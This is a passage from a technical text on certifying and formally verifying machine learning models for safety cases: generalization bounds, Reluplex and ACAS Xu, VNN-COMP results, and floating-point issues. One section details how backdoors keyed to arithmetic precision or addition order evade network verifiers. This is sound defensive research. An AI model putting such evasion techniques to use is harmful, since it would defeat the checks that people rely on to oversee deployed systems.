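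For a safety model with 8 billion weights, the smallest change that Lamb and colleagues consider can be described in 80 bits. With 792 examples and 95% confidence, the formula above then gives a margin of about 0.2. For a model with a billion weights, they certified an error of at most 39.4% from 792 examples, and the measured test error was 20.4%. With 300,567 examples of a different kind, the bound was 22.6% and the test error was 21.3%. Standard fine-tuning, with descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits, gave a vacuous bound even on the larger data set. The 8 billion original weights add nothing to the description length only if they do not depend on the certification data. This is hard to establish for public data sets, because the original developers may have trained on them.

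### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Compression bounds apply to the compressed network, which is often less accurate than the one a team wants to install. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify the original network f with the help of a surrogate h, a second network whose error they can bound. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two networks disagree. It follows that

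error of f ≤ error of h + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires only fresh, unlabeled inputs. The table gives 99% confidence upper bounds on the error of f for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10.

| Basis of the limit | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
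| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Earlier method that partitions the inputs | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Earlier method based on the size of the weights | 3.14 × 10⁸% | 3.80 × 10²¹% |
| *Measured test error of f, for comparison* | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The tightest limits come from an ordinary held-out test, which runs the surrogate on labelled data it has not seen. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on about 9,000 CIFAR10 images. If someone labelled those images and f got 5.84% of them wrong, a standard binomial calculation would limit its error to about 6.5%, far below 17.36%. The surrogate is therefore mainly useful where labels are expensive and unlabelled data are plentiful.

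The same inequality can compare a network with its rounded version. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the difference in error between the original and a 4-bit version at about 2 percentage points. A team could use such a result in the deployment stage of AMLAS, where it has to show that conversion has not damaged the model.

### What a bound adds to a clean test set

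Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data. On their two smallest data sets, the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the examples (roughly 80 and 130). On a set of 28,984 examples, 1% was enough. On the largest set, the two methods stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. A team that can spare a few hundred labelled examples will usually get a better guarantee from testing, and the argument will be much simpler to explain to a regulator.

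The theory is still useful when developers have used the test set to choose a model. If they compare 1,000 finished models on the same 40,000 examples and install the best, the union bound over those models raises MLCert's ε only from 0.016 to 0.019. The bound requires the list of models to be complete before the test. If developers build new models in response to the scores, the list has to include every model they might have built, and it can become enormous.

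A bound from training data also suits a component that retrains itself, since it covers whichever model retraining produces and does not require a new test set each time. Bagnall and Stewart suggest also using the bound as a specification within a larger proof. If a network approximates a braking rule with a known error rate, a proof assistant could combine that rate with a proof about the brakes to show that a car probably stops in time. A bound from held-out data can serve the same purpose, and MLCert includes a Coq proof of that bound too.

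Both kinds of bound concern average accuracy, so like the pooled stop-sign score, they can hide a detector's failure to ever recognize people in wheelchairs. Testers can find such a failure by collecting enough pictures of wheelchair users and reporting the result on them separately. A margin of 0.016 is also much too wide for the cart's claim 1a, which requires 99.9%. Demonstrating very low failure rates takes more specialized tests.

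### When the data change

Violating the i.i.d. assumption harms training bounds more than held-out bounds. Suppose MLCert's examples had been video frames in groups of 100 near-copies. The 240,000 training examples would then count as about 2,400 independent ones, and ε for the smaller network would rise tenfold to 1.52, which is vacuous. The held-out ε would rise to 0.16, which is poor but still informative.

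Neither guarantee covers a change in the source of the data. Bagnall and Stewart note that theirs does not cover an attacker who corrupts the training data, interference with the sampling, or a shift in the examples after deployment. For the safety judges, Lamb and colleagues exclude any change to the supervised model, its settings, its standing instructions or the mix of requests from users. Developers change most of these routinely, and users who want to get around a safety judge will change their requests on purpose.

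The theorems can be extended to a shift of limited size. Suppose that 5% of the cart's December images show something absent from the original data, such as people in hooded coats, and that the other 95% come from the original distribution. If the detector's error on the original distribution is 0.1%, its error in December is at most 5.1%. Nearly all of that limit comes from the 5% figure, which someone still has to justify.

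Testing again is usually easier. With about 920 independent, labelled December images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Getting the same margin from training data would take 2.2 million December images, even for MLCert's smaller network.

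## Proving properties of a trained network

A generalization bound limits a model's average error rate, but it cannot rule out an error on any particular input. Verifying the trained model can sometimes rule out such errors. Once its weights are fixed, a neural network is a mathematical function, so engineers can treat it like the cart's `limit_speed` program and ask whether every input that satisfies a precondition leads to an output that satisfies a postcondition.

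Each unit in a network adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit is "active" when its sum is positive and "inactive" otherwise.

### What local robustness means

A classifier f computes a score for every class and decides on the class with the highest score. Let x be an input with the correct label y, and let ε be a limit on how far the input may change. According to the definition that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give in *When to Trust AI*, f is locally robust at x if

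for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring class of f(x′) is y.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ often means the largest change to any single entry. On images whose brightness values run from 0 to 255, an ε of 1/255 of the full range lets every value move up or down by one level at once. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, the region contains about 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test individually.

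An adversarial example is an input in the region that leads to a different decision. In one dashboard image that Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce, turning a single pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. They define the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which the decision stays the same. This definition uses the network's decision instead of the correct label, so a network that mistakes a worker for a shelf can have a large safe radius around the mistake.

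### Loose bounds and case splitting

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the specification requires the output never to exceed 1. Interval propagation, the simplest method, calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The method treats the two differences as independent, but they are opposites, so the units can't both reach 1. Astrée, the tool that checks avionics code for run-time errors, is based on the same theory of safe approximation, and its false alarms have the same kind of cause.

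Splitting into cases recovers the lost information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit is 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Linear bound propagation proves the same limit without splitting. If a unit's sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its ReLU is never above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

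Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1. The x₁ and x₂ terms cancel because the method keeps the formulas in terms of x₁ and x₂ until the end.

Cancellation is not always so complete. For the output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), intervals again give a limit of 2, and the lines add up to x₁ + ½, which can reach 1.5. The true maximum is 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the linear limit is still 1.5, so this case must be split again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. When that sum is negative, the output is x₁ − x₂; otherwise it is 2x₁ − 1. Neither exceeds 1, so the three cases together prove that the output never exceeds 1.

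This procedure, called branch and bound, splits only where the current bound is too weak. In the worst case it still has to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units in a network with n units, which is about 10⁹⁰ combinations for 300 units. Usually far fewer matter, because a unit that stays active, or stays inactive, throughout the region never needs splitting. Most units stay fixed in this way over a small region around one image, so the difficulty depends heavily on the size of the region as well as the size of the network.

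Interval and linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown". Splitting the problem into enough cases makes them complete for ReLU networks, but may require a prohibitive amount of computation.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as satisfying an arbitrary logical formula, because a network can encode the formula. Inputs of 1 and 0 represent true and false. The condition "a or b or not c" is then 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so it can detect inputs in between. A network built from these pieces has an input that meets all the conditions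 only if the formula has a solution. Unless P = NP, every complete verifier will therefore be slow on some networks, though not necessarily on the network in a particular aircraft.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex, the tool Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that violates the specification. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Each unit has one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and the tool at first allows these values to be inconsistent with the ReLU. It fixes the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after fixing that unit five times. After splitting about 10% of the units, the tool could often determine the state of all the others. If the search covers every case without finding a violation, the property holds.

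With a limit of four hours per problem, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three, and two of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved none. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, later extended the approach to other piecewise-linear functions and could divide one problem among many processors.

The main application was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn. The original design stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak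 or strong turns to either side.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
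| In one range of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
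| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot exclude a bad output between the simulated points. The proofs cover every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges. They also concern properties that matter to pilots and engineers, because the inputs are physical quantities and the required advice is easy to write down. They do not establish that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which depends on the whole system.

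The 35 violations in the second row did not lead to a repair. People decided afterwards that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. That may be the right decision, but a safety case should record that the requirement changed after the network failed it, because otherwise a reader will see only the properties that were kept.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

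Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and set a time limit for each query, which consists of a network and a property to prove or refute. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in its ranking, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both competitions.

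α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to the lines that bound each ReLU from below. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the tool tunes the slopes to get the best overall bound. In the first small network above, slopes of 1 and 0 for the two units give a lower limit of −1, while equal slopes cancel and give the correct limit of 0. The β part feeds the extra information from each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, back into the linear bounds. In 2025 the developers added a step that discards parts of a region already known to be safe. On one set of control problems, Kaulen and colleagues report, it reduced the running time by more than half.

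In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and gave no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

| Networks | Number of weights | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
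| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity, output in the expected range | 62 of 62 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, larger photographs | 138 million | Robustness to changes in between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness with ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
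| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 36 of 45, all violations |

The ACAS Xu networks have become easy to verify. Three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than 3 seconds on each of the first 45. In 2017, proving the first property took an average of nearly three hours per network.

Network size is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGGNet-16 queries and only 62% of the transformer queries. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and both operations are harder to enclose between straight lines. Even these transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them for verification. The competition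 also used a much reduced version of the YOLO detector, with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to verify was that the detector still finds the object with at least one box after a small change to the image, and α,β-CROWN settled 66 of 72 queries.

The solve rates do not measure the share of images on which a network is robust. Benchmark designers often remove queries that a simple method can answer, and for the transformers they also removed queries for which a standard attack found a counterexample. A less selective test used six image networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN tried to prove robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each image. It ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 queries overall and on 14% for one of the networks.

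The traffic-sign result is the most troubling one for the road-sign detector in the York example. No tool proved any property of these networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save energy. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, for changes of 1 to 15 levels in each pixel value. These counterexamples are evidence against the networks, and a safety case ought to include such evidence as well.

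A counterexample can be checked by running the network, but trusting an answer of "proved" means trusting the verifier. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave incorrect answers, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94. A new tool, Agate, gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. ACT reported that all 200 properties in the transformer benchmark hold, far more than any other tool did. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

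The verifier is therefore a substantial part of an assurance case's trusted base. The competition's organizers eventually want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would allow the same division of labour as with the perceptron's weights. Rounding errors in the verifier and the network raise further problems about whether a proof covers the program that runs.

### Linear models, trees and ensembles

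Most research on verifying trained models concerns neural networks, but Urban and Miné also review methods for support vector machines and decision tree ensembles. Exact answers are often easier to get for these models.

Proving that a linear model's prediction is robust takes only one calculation. If each input may change by at most ε, the sum w·x can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The perceptron that learned to predict tipping loads had weights of −0.2 for width and 0.2 for height. For a load 0.6 metres wide and 0.8 metres high, its sum was 0.04. Errors of up to ε metres in both measurements change the sum by at most 0.4ε, so the prediction is robust to any error below 0.1 metres. This calculation stays easy with a million inputs, but it can become hard if the inputs must also satisfy other conditions. For example, if each input records whether a given item is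 in the load and the load has a weight limit, finding the highest possible score is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the height is above 0.7 metres, and gives a fixed answer at the end of each path, called a leaf. The inputs that lead to each leaf form a box. To verify a tree, a program checks which boxes overlap the region of interest and whether their answers are allowed. A tree with 1,000 leaves takes 1,000 quick checks.

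Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, which brings back the problem of loose bounds. Suppose one tree outputs 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and another does the reverse. Their sum is always 1, but adding their maximum outputs gives an upper bound of 2. An exact method has to determine which leaves the same input can reach.

In general this is NP-hard too. A tree with three yes-or-no questions can output 1 if a condition such as "a or b or not c" holds and 0 otherwise. With one tree for each condition in a formula, the sum reaches the number of trees only if a single input satisfies all the conditions. The difficulty depends greatly on the number of inputs. If a forest uses two inputs and compares each with 100 thresholds, the thresholds divide the plane into 10,201 cells, which a program can check one by one. With 30 inputs there are about 10⁶⁰ cells. Local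 robustness is easier to check than these counts suggest, because only thresholds inside the small region matter, much as only the ReLUs that can change state matter in a network.

### Certificates that hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for exact verification. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g considers many copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the class that f gives most often. If the probability of that class is at least p, and p is above ½, then g's decision cannot change for any x′ within a distance of

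σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one. The theorem makes no assumption about how f works, so the number of weights does not matter.

The theorem is exact, but nobody knows p for a large network, so developers estimate it by sampling, which makes the certificate probabilistic. Suppose f gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies of an image. If p were below 0.9931, this would happen less than once in 1,000 times, so p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the certified radius is 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would still be only 0.95. A distance of 0.62, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small photograph, allows each value to change by nearly 3 of the 255 brightness levels. For an image with 150,528 values, the same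 distance allows a change of only 0.4 of a level in each.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a team that issues 10,000 of them may see about ten errors. A sound exact verifier doesn't have this chance of error. The certificates also apply only to g, so they don't cover a cart that runs f. Running g requires evaluating the network many times for every camera frame, and each decision also depends on a finite sample.

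Some tools in the 2026 competition also gave answers that were not proofs. One method in NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses statistical sampling to handle larger networks and offers only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and reports that a property holds if these outputs don't violate it. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox settled every query on two benchmarks but gave two incorrect answers on another. A safety case can use such results if it labels them as statistical or experimental evidence and states the chance of error where known.

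### What a robustness proof adds to a safety case

Claim 1a in the cart's safety case is that the software reports a person in view at least 99.9% of the time. A robustness proof for one test image covers only images in which every pixel is almost unchanged. Camera noise alone will typically make two frames of the same motionless scene differ by more than one brightness level somewhere, and a person who takes half a step changes thousands of pixels by much more. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a physical change, the movement of a camera in a room. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries, but the largest movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

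*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's failure rate by weighting each wrong answer according to how likely its input is to occur in use. The regions around a few thousand test images therefore carry almost no weight, because the cart will practically never encounter an image inside one. Bensalem and colleagues also doubted that verification would scale to modern networks. The VGGNet-16 results have made that objection partly outdated, but faster tools do not make images in those regions any more likely to occur.

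Local proofs and a held-out test can together support a claim about unseen data that neither could support alone. One of the six networks trained for easy verification, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2 levels per value would alter the correct answer. If the images are i.i.d. and nobody used them to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points. So, with 99% confidence, the network will classify at least 64.5% of new images from the same source correctly, and will still do so under any such change.

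The claim is also weak. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design had an accuracy of 57.2% and a proved share of 35.5%. The ordinary network in Bazinet and colleagues' experiments classified about 94% of such photographs correctly. Training a network to resist small changes seems to reduce its accuracy a good deal, so the cart's designers would have to ask whether anyone is likely to attack its camera. If an attack is unlikely, a detector that misses more people in exchange for proved robustness is less safe.

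The argument is stronger when the region represents a meaningful set of inputs. One benchmark tests networks that recognize when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and each property covers the smallest box that contains a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of 1,080 such properties, including some about medical questions, and refuted the rest. But a box contains many points that match no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

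When a network has only a few physical inputs, a proof can cover its whole operating domain. Suppose the cart's developers replace the tipping rule with a small network that takes a load's width and height. They could then prove that the network never reports a load as stable if its height is more than twice its width, for every size of load the cart can carry. That property does not depend on test examples. It would directly support a sub-claim of claim 2, although other evidence would still have to show that the rule about height and width is sensible. Nine control tasks in the competition have properties of this kind, which must hold for every state in a bounded range of two to six variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries about them.

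A proof that compares two networks doesn't require a definition of a person or a stop sign. The competition's new specification format, released in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks. A team could use it to specify that the rounded network on the cart's computer always gives the same output as the original, within a stated tolerance. EASA expects formal methods to be necessary for this check after conversion. For a camera network, proving agreement on every possible image may still be infeasible, and proving it only near the test images has the same limited coverage as local robustness.

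## Whether the proof covers the program that runs

A neural network verifier reads a file that describes a network and usually proves a property of that network assuming exact arithmetic. The warehouse cart runs a compiled program that rounds the result of nearly every operation. If the program behaves differently from the network described in the file, a correct proof may not apply to the cart.

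### From training code to the chip

Developers often write and train a network in PyTorch, a widely used Python library, and then export it to ONNX, a file format that lists the network's operations and the data passing between them. The verifier reads the ONNX file. For the cart, a compiler turns the network into code for the onboard chip. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, describe mismatches that can arise along this route. Some of them could affect the cart like this:

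| Step | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Preparation of the input | The training code scales brightness to between 0 and 1, but the cart's software leaves it between 0 and 255 |
| Export | Control flow, meaning of operations | The exporter records one run on a bright image and so omits a step that brightens dark ones |
| Compilation | Padding, layout of the data | The compiled code expects the colour values in a different order |
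| Execution | Rounding, order of additions | A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and combines them in varying order |

Padding determines which values a filter uses for pixels beyond the edge of an image. If every pixel has brightness 5, a filter that averages three adjacent pixels gives 5 inside the image. At the edge it gives 5 if the library repeats the last pixel, but about 3.3 if the library uses 0. The meaning of an ONNX file also depends on the version of the operator set it uses.

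Comparing the outputs of the original and compiled networks on a few hundred images will reveal most mistakes of this kind, though not the missing brightening step if all the images are bright. Differences in rounding are harder to rule out. Suppose the cart brakes when a score exceeds 0.6, and the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, so the cart brakes. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6, so it doesn't. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, fixes the result of each addition but not the order in which a library adds the numbers. For functions such as tanh, even the result of a single operation can vary between systems.

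### Two attacks on verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs that a network gets wrong even though a verifier has reported that it can't. They trained two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR10 photographs, and checked local robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness around it. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted variation that came closest to a wrong answer, and randomly changed the pixels by at most 0.0000002 until the running network gave a wrong answer.

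They tried this on 32 images per network, with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, the sliding-filter operation in image networks. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, and a cart that nobody is attacking will rarely encounter such an image, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary images.

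CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, was not vulnerable to this attack because its looser bounds could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digit images. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN give a wrong result. In exact arithmetic, the network's two scores were always 0 and 0.0000001, so its decision could never change. Rounding errors pushed the first score above the second in all five implementations.

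Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain the problem more generally. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the exact output, and practically sound if they enclose every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval propagation is practically sound if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the program. If the program may add in any order, the intervals miss possible results for some sums. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't solve this.

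They then planted backdoors in a digit-recognition network with 98.11% accuracy. Each backdoor contains a unit that adds up fixed numbers to detect how the computer does arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) has no exact 32-bit representation and is rounded to 2²⁴. The hardest backdoor to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a similarly large number and subtracts it again. The result is 512 if the computer works from left to right, but 0 if the large number comes first, because each 1 is then lost to rounding. Triggering a backdoor lowers the network's accuracy to 0.11%.

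| Trigger | Where it switched on | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision different from the verifier's | At the targeted precision | All eight |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | Five of eight test environments | None |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | One of eight | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | None of eight | All eight |

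β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the verification competitions. The other four verifiers were DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. Szász and colleagues attribute their success on the third backdoor to luck, since nothing in these methods guarantees it.

The test setup also matters. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network with the easiest backdoor had normal accuracy when it processed ten images at a time, but got nearly all of them wrong when it processed them one at a time. A team could test the network in batches of ten, approve it, and then install it on a cart that processes one frame at a time.

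Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such weights. The attack is a concern for teams that start from someone else's weights, as the developers of the road-sign detector did. Looking for suspiciously large numbers is only a partial defence because, as Jia and Rinard point out, an attacker can spread a large factor over several layers.

### Leaving room for rounding

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not solve this problem, because the cart still rounds. One remedy is to fix the order of additions on the cart and make the verifier follow it. According to *TAO* (2025), systems that remove this kind of variation run somewhat slower and take extra engineering work. *TAO* instead accepts any result within a tolerance calculated for each operation.

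A verifier can also allow for the largest rounding error that any order of addition could produce. If nothing overflows, the error from adding n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values), where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. For the hardest backdoor, with 2²⁴ as the large number, this bound is about 1,026. The exact sum is 512, so the computed sum could be 0, and a verifier that used this formula would not report the network as safe. For a more typical unit, which adds 1,000 products with absolute values totalling 100, the error is at most about 0.006. If a final decision depends on this sum, it is safe in any order of addition when the exact score clears the threshold by more than that error.

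In a deep network, rounding errors from early layers pass through later ones, so the allowance for them can grow until it exceeds the margin. George and colleagues prove in Lean how such error limits combine from one operation to the next. Jia and Rinard warn against the shortcut of verifying robustness for ε = 0.1 and then promising it only for 0.09999. Nobody has calculated whether the difference covers the rounding error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also treat floating-point arithmetic as part of the verification problem.

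Jia and Rinard's preferred alternatives include restricting the network's weights and values to coarse steps. If all weights and all values between layers are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below 1/512, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256, whatever the order of additions. This makes a proof apply to the running program, but it doesn't make the network robust. The competition's traffic-sign networks had even coarser weights, and α,β-CROWN refuted most of their properties.

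### Writing the software inside a proof assistant

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a training system written in an early version of Lean. Training relies on the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes with each weight. Certigrad's models can include random steps, so the program computes random estimates of the gradient. The main theorem states that these estimates are correct on average.

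Selsam and colleagues' introductory example is the function log(1 + eˣ), whose derivative is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). If a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) instead, a test at x = 0 won't reveal the mistake, because both formulas give ½. In an attempted proof, Lean reduces the problem to showing that 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). This equation is false for every x except 0, and its right-hand side is the formula the programmer needed. Selsam and colleagues found two of their own errors this way while proving a faster version of Certigrad correct.

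Certigrad trained an image model as well as Google's TensorFlow did and took 7% longer per pass through the data. However, its theorem is about real numbers, while the program that ran used floating-point numbers and an unverified library for matrix operations. The theorem is also of limited use in a safety case for a model that stays fixed after training, because a wrong gradient would probably produce a worse model, which tests could reveal.

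George and colleagues built TorchLean in the current version of Lean, and it covers running a network as well as training it. Developers define the network once, in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean converts it into a graph of operations with exact definitions. TorchLean uses this graph to run the network, compute gradients, calculate bounds and check certificates. Lean rejects a graph whose data have incompatible shapes. George and colleagues proved that the conversion preserves a network's results, but so far only for a restricted class of programs.

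The graph can also be evaluated with different kinds of numbers, including exact real numbers, intervals and a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers proved that basic operations in the 32-bit model return the exact answer rounded once, provided no overflow or NaN occurs.

Their theorem about backpropagation, the method that computes gradients, has the form

backprop(G, x, s) = J(x)ᵀ s.

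Here x contains the inputs and weights of the graph G, J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every entry of x, and s assigns a weight to each output. For a single output with s = 1, the result is the ordinary gradient. If G computes ReLU(wz) with w = 2 and z = 3, backpropagation must return 3 for w and 2 for z. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a correct derivative rule for each operation. It also excludes points where a derivative doesn't exist, such as w = 0 in this example, although the program still returns a number there.

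The 32-bit model is far too slow for everyday use. One step in the design of a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, which was about 80,000 times faster. For larger examples, TorchLean therefore calls GPU code that nobody has proved correct. For attention, the central operation of most language models, George and colleagues proved that the definition of a fast version equals that of the standard one. They tested the GPU code that implements the fast version but did not prove it correct.

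### Certificates from untrusted verifiers

The verifier may also contain mistakes, as the incorrect answers in the 2026 competition showed. Proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). The alternative is to let an untrusted verifier do the search and have a small program check the result, as with the perceptron's weights. When the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it has to supply a certificate that the small program can check.

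Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their example is a network with inputs x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Its first unit computes v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its second computes the output, v₂ = ReLU(−2v₁). The claim is that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate is a tree with three cases, each ending in a contradiction:

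- If the first unit is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1, so the difference is at least 1.
- If the first unit is active and the second is inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, −2(x₁ − x₂) must be at least 0. But it is at most −2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = −2.

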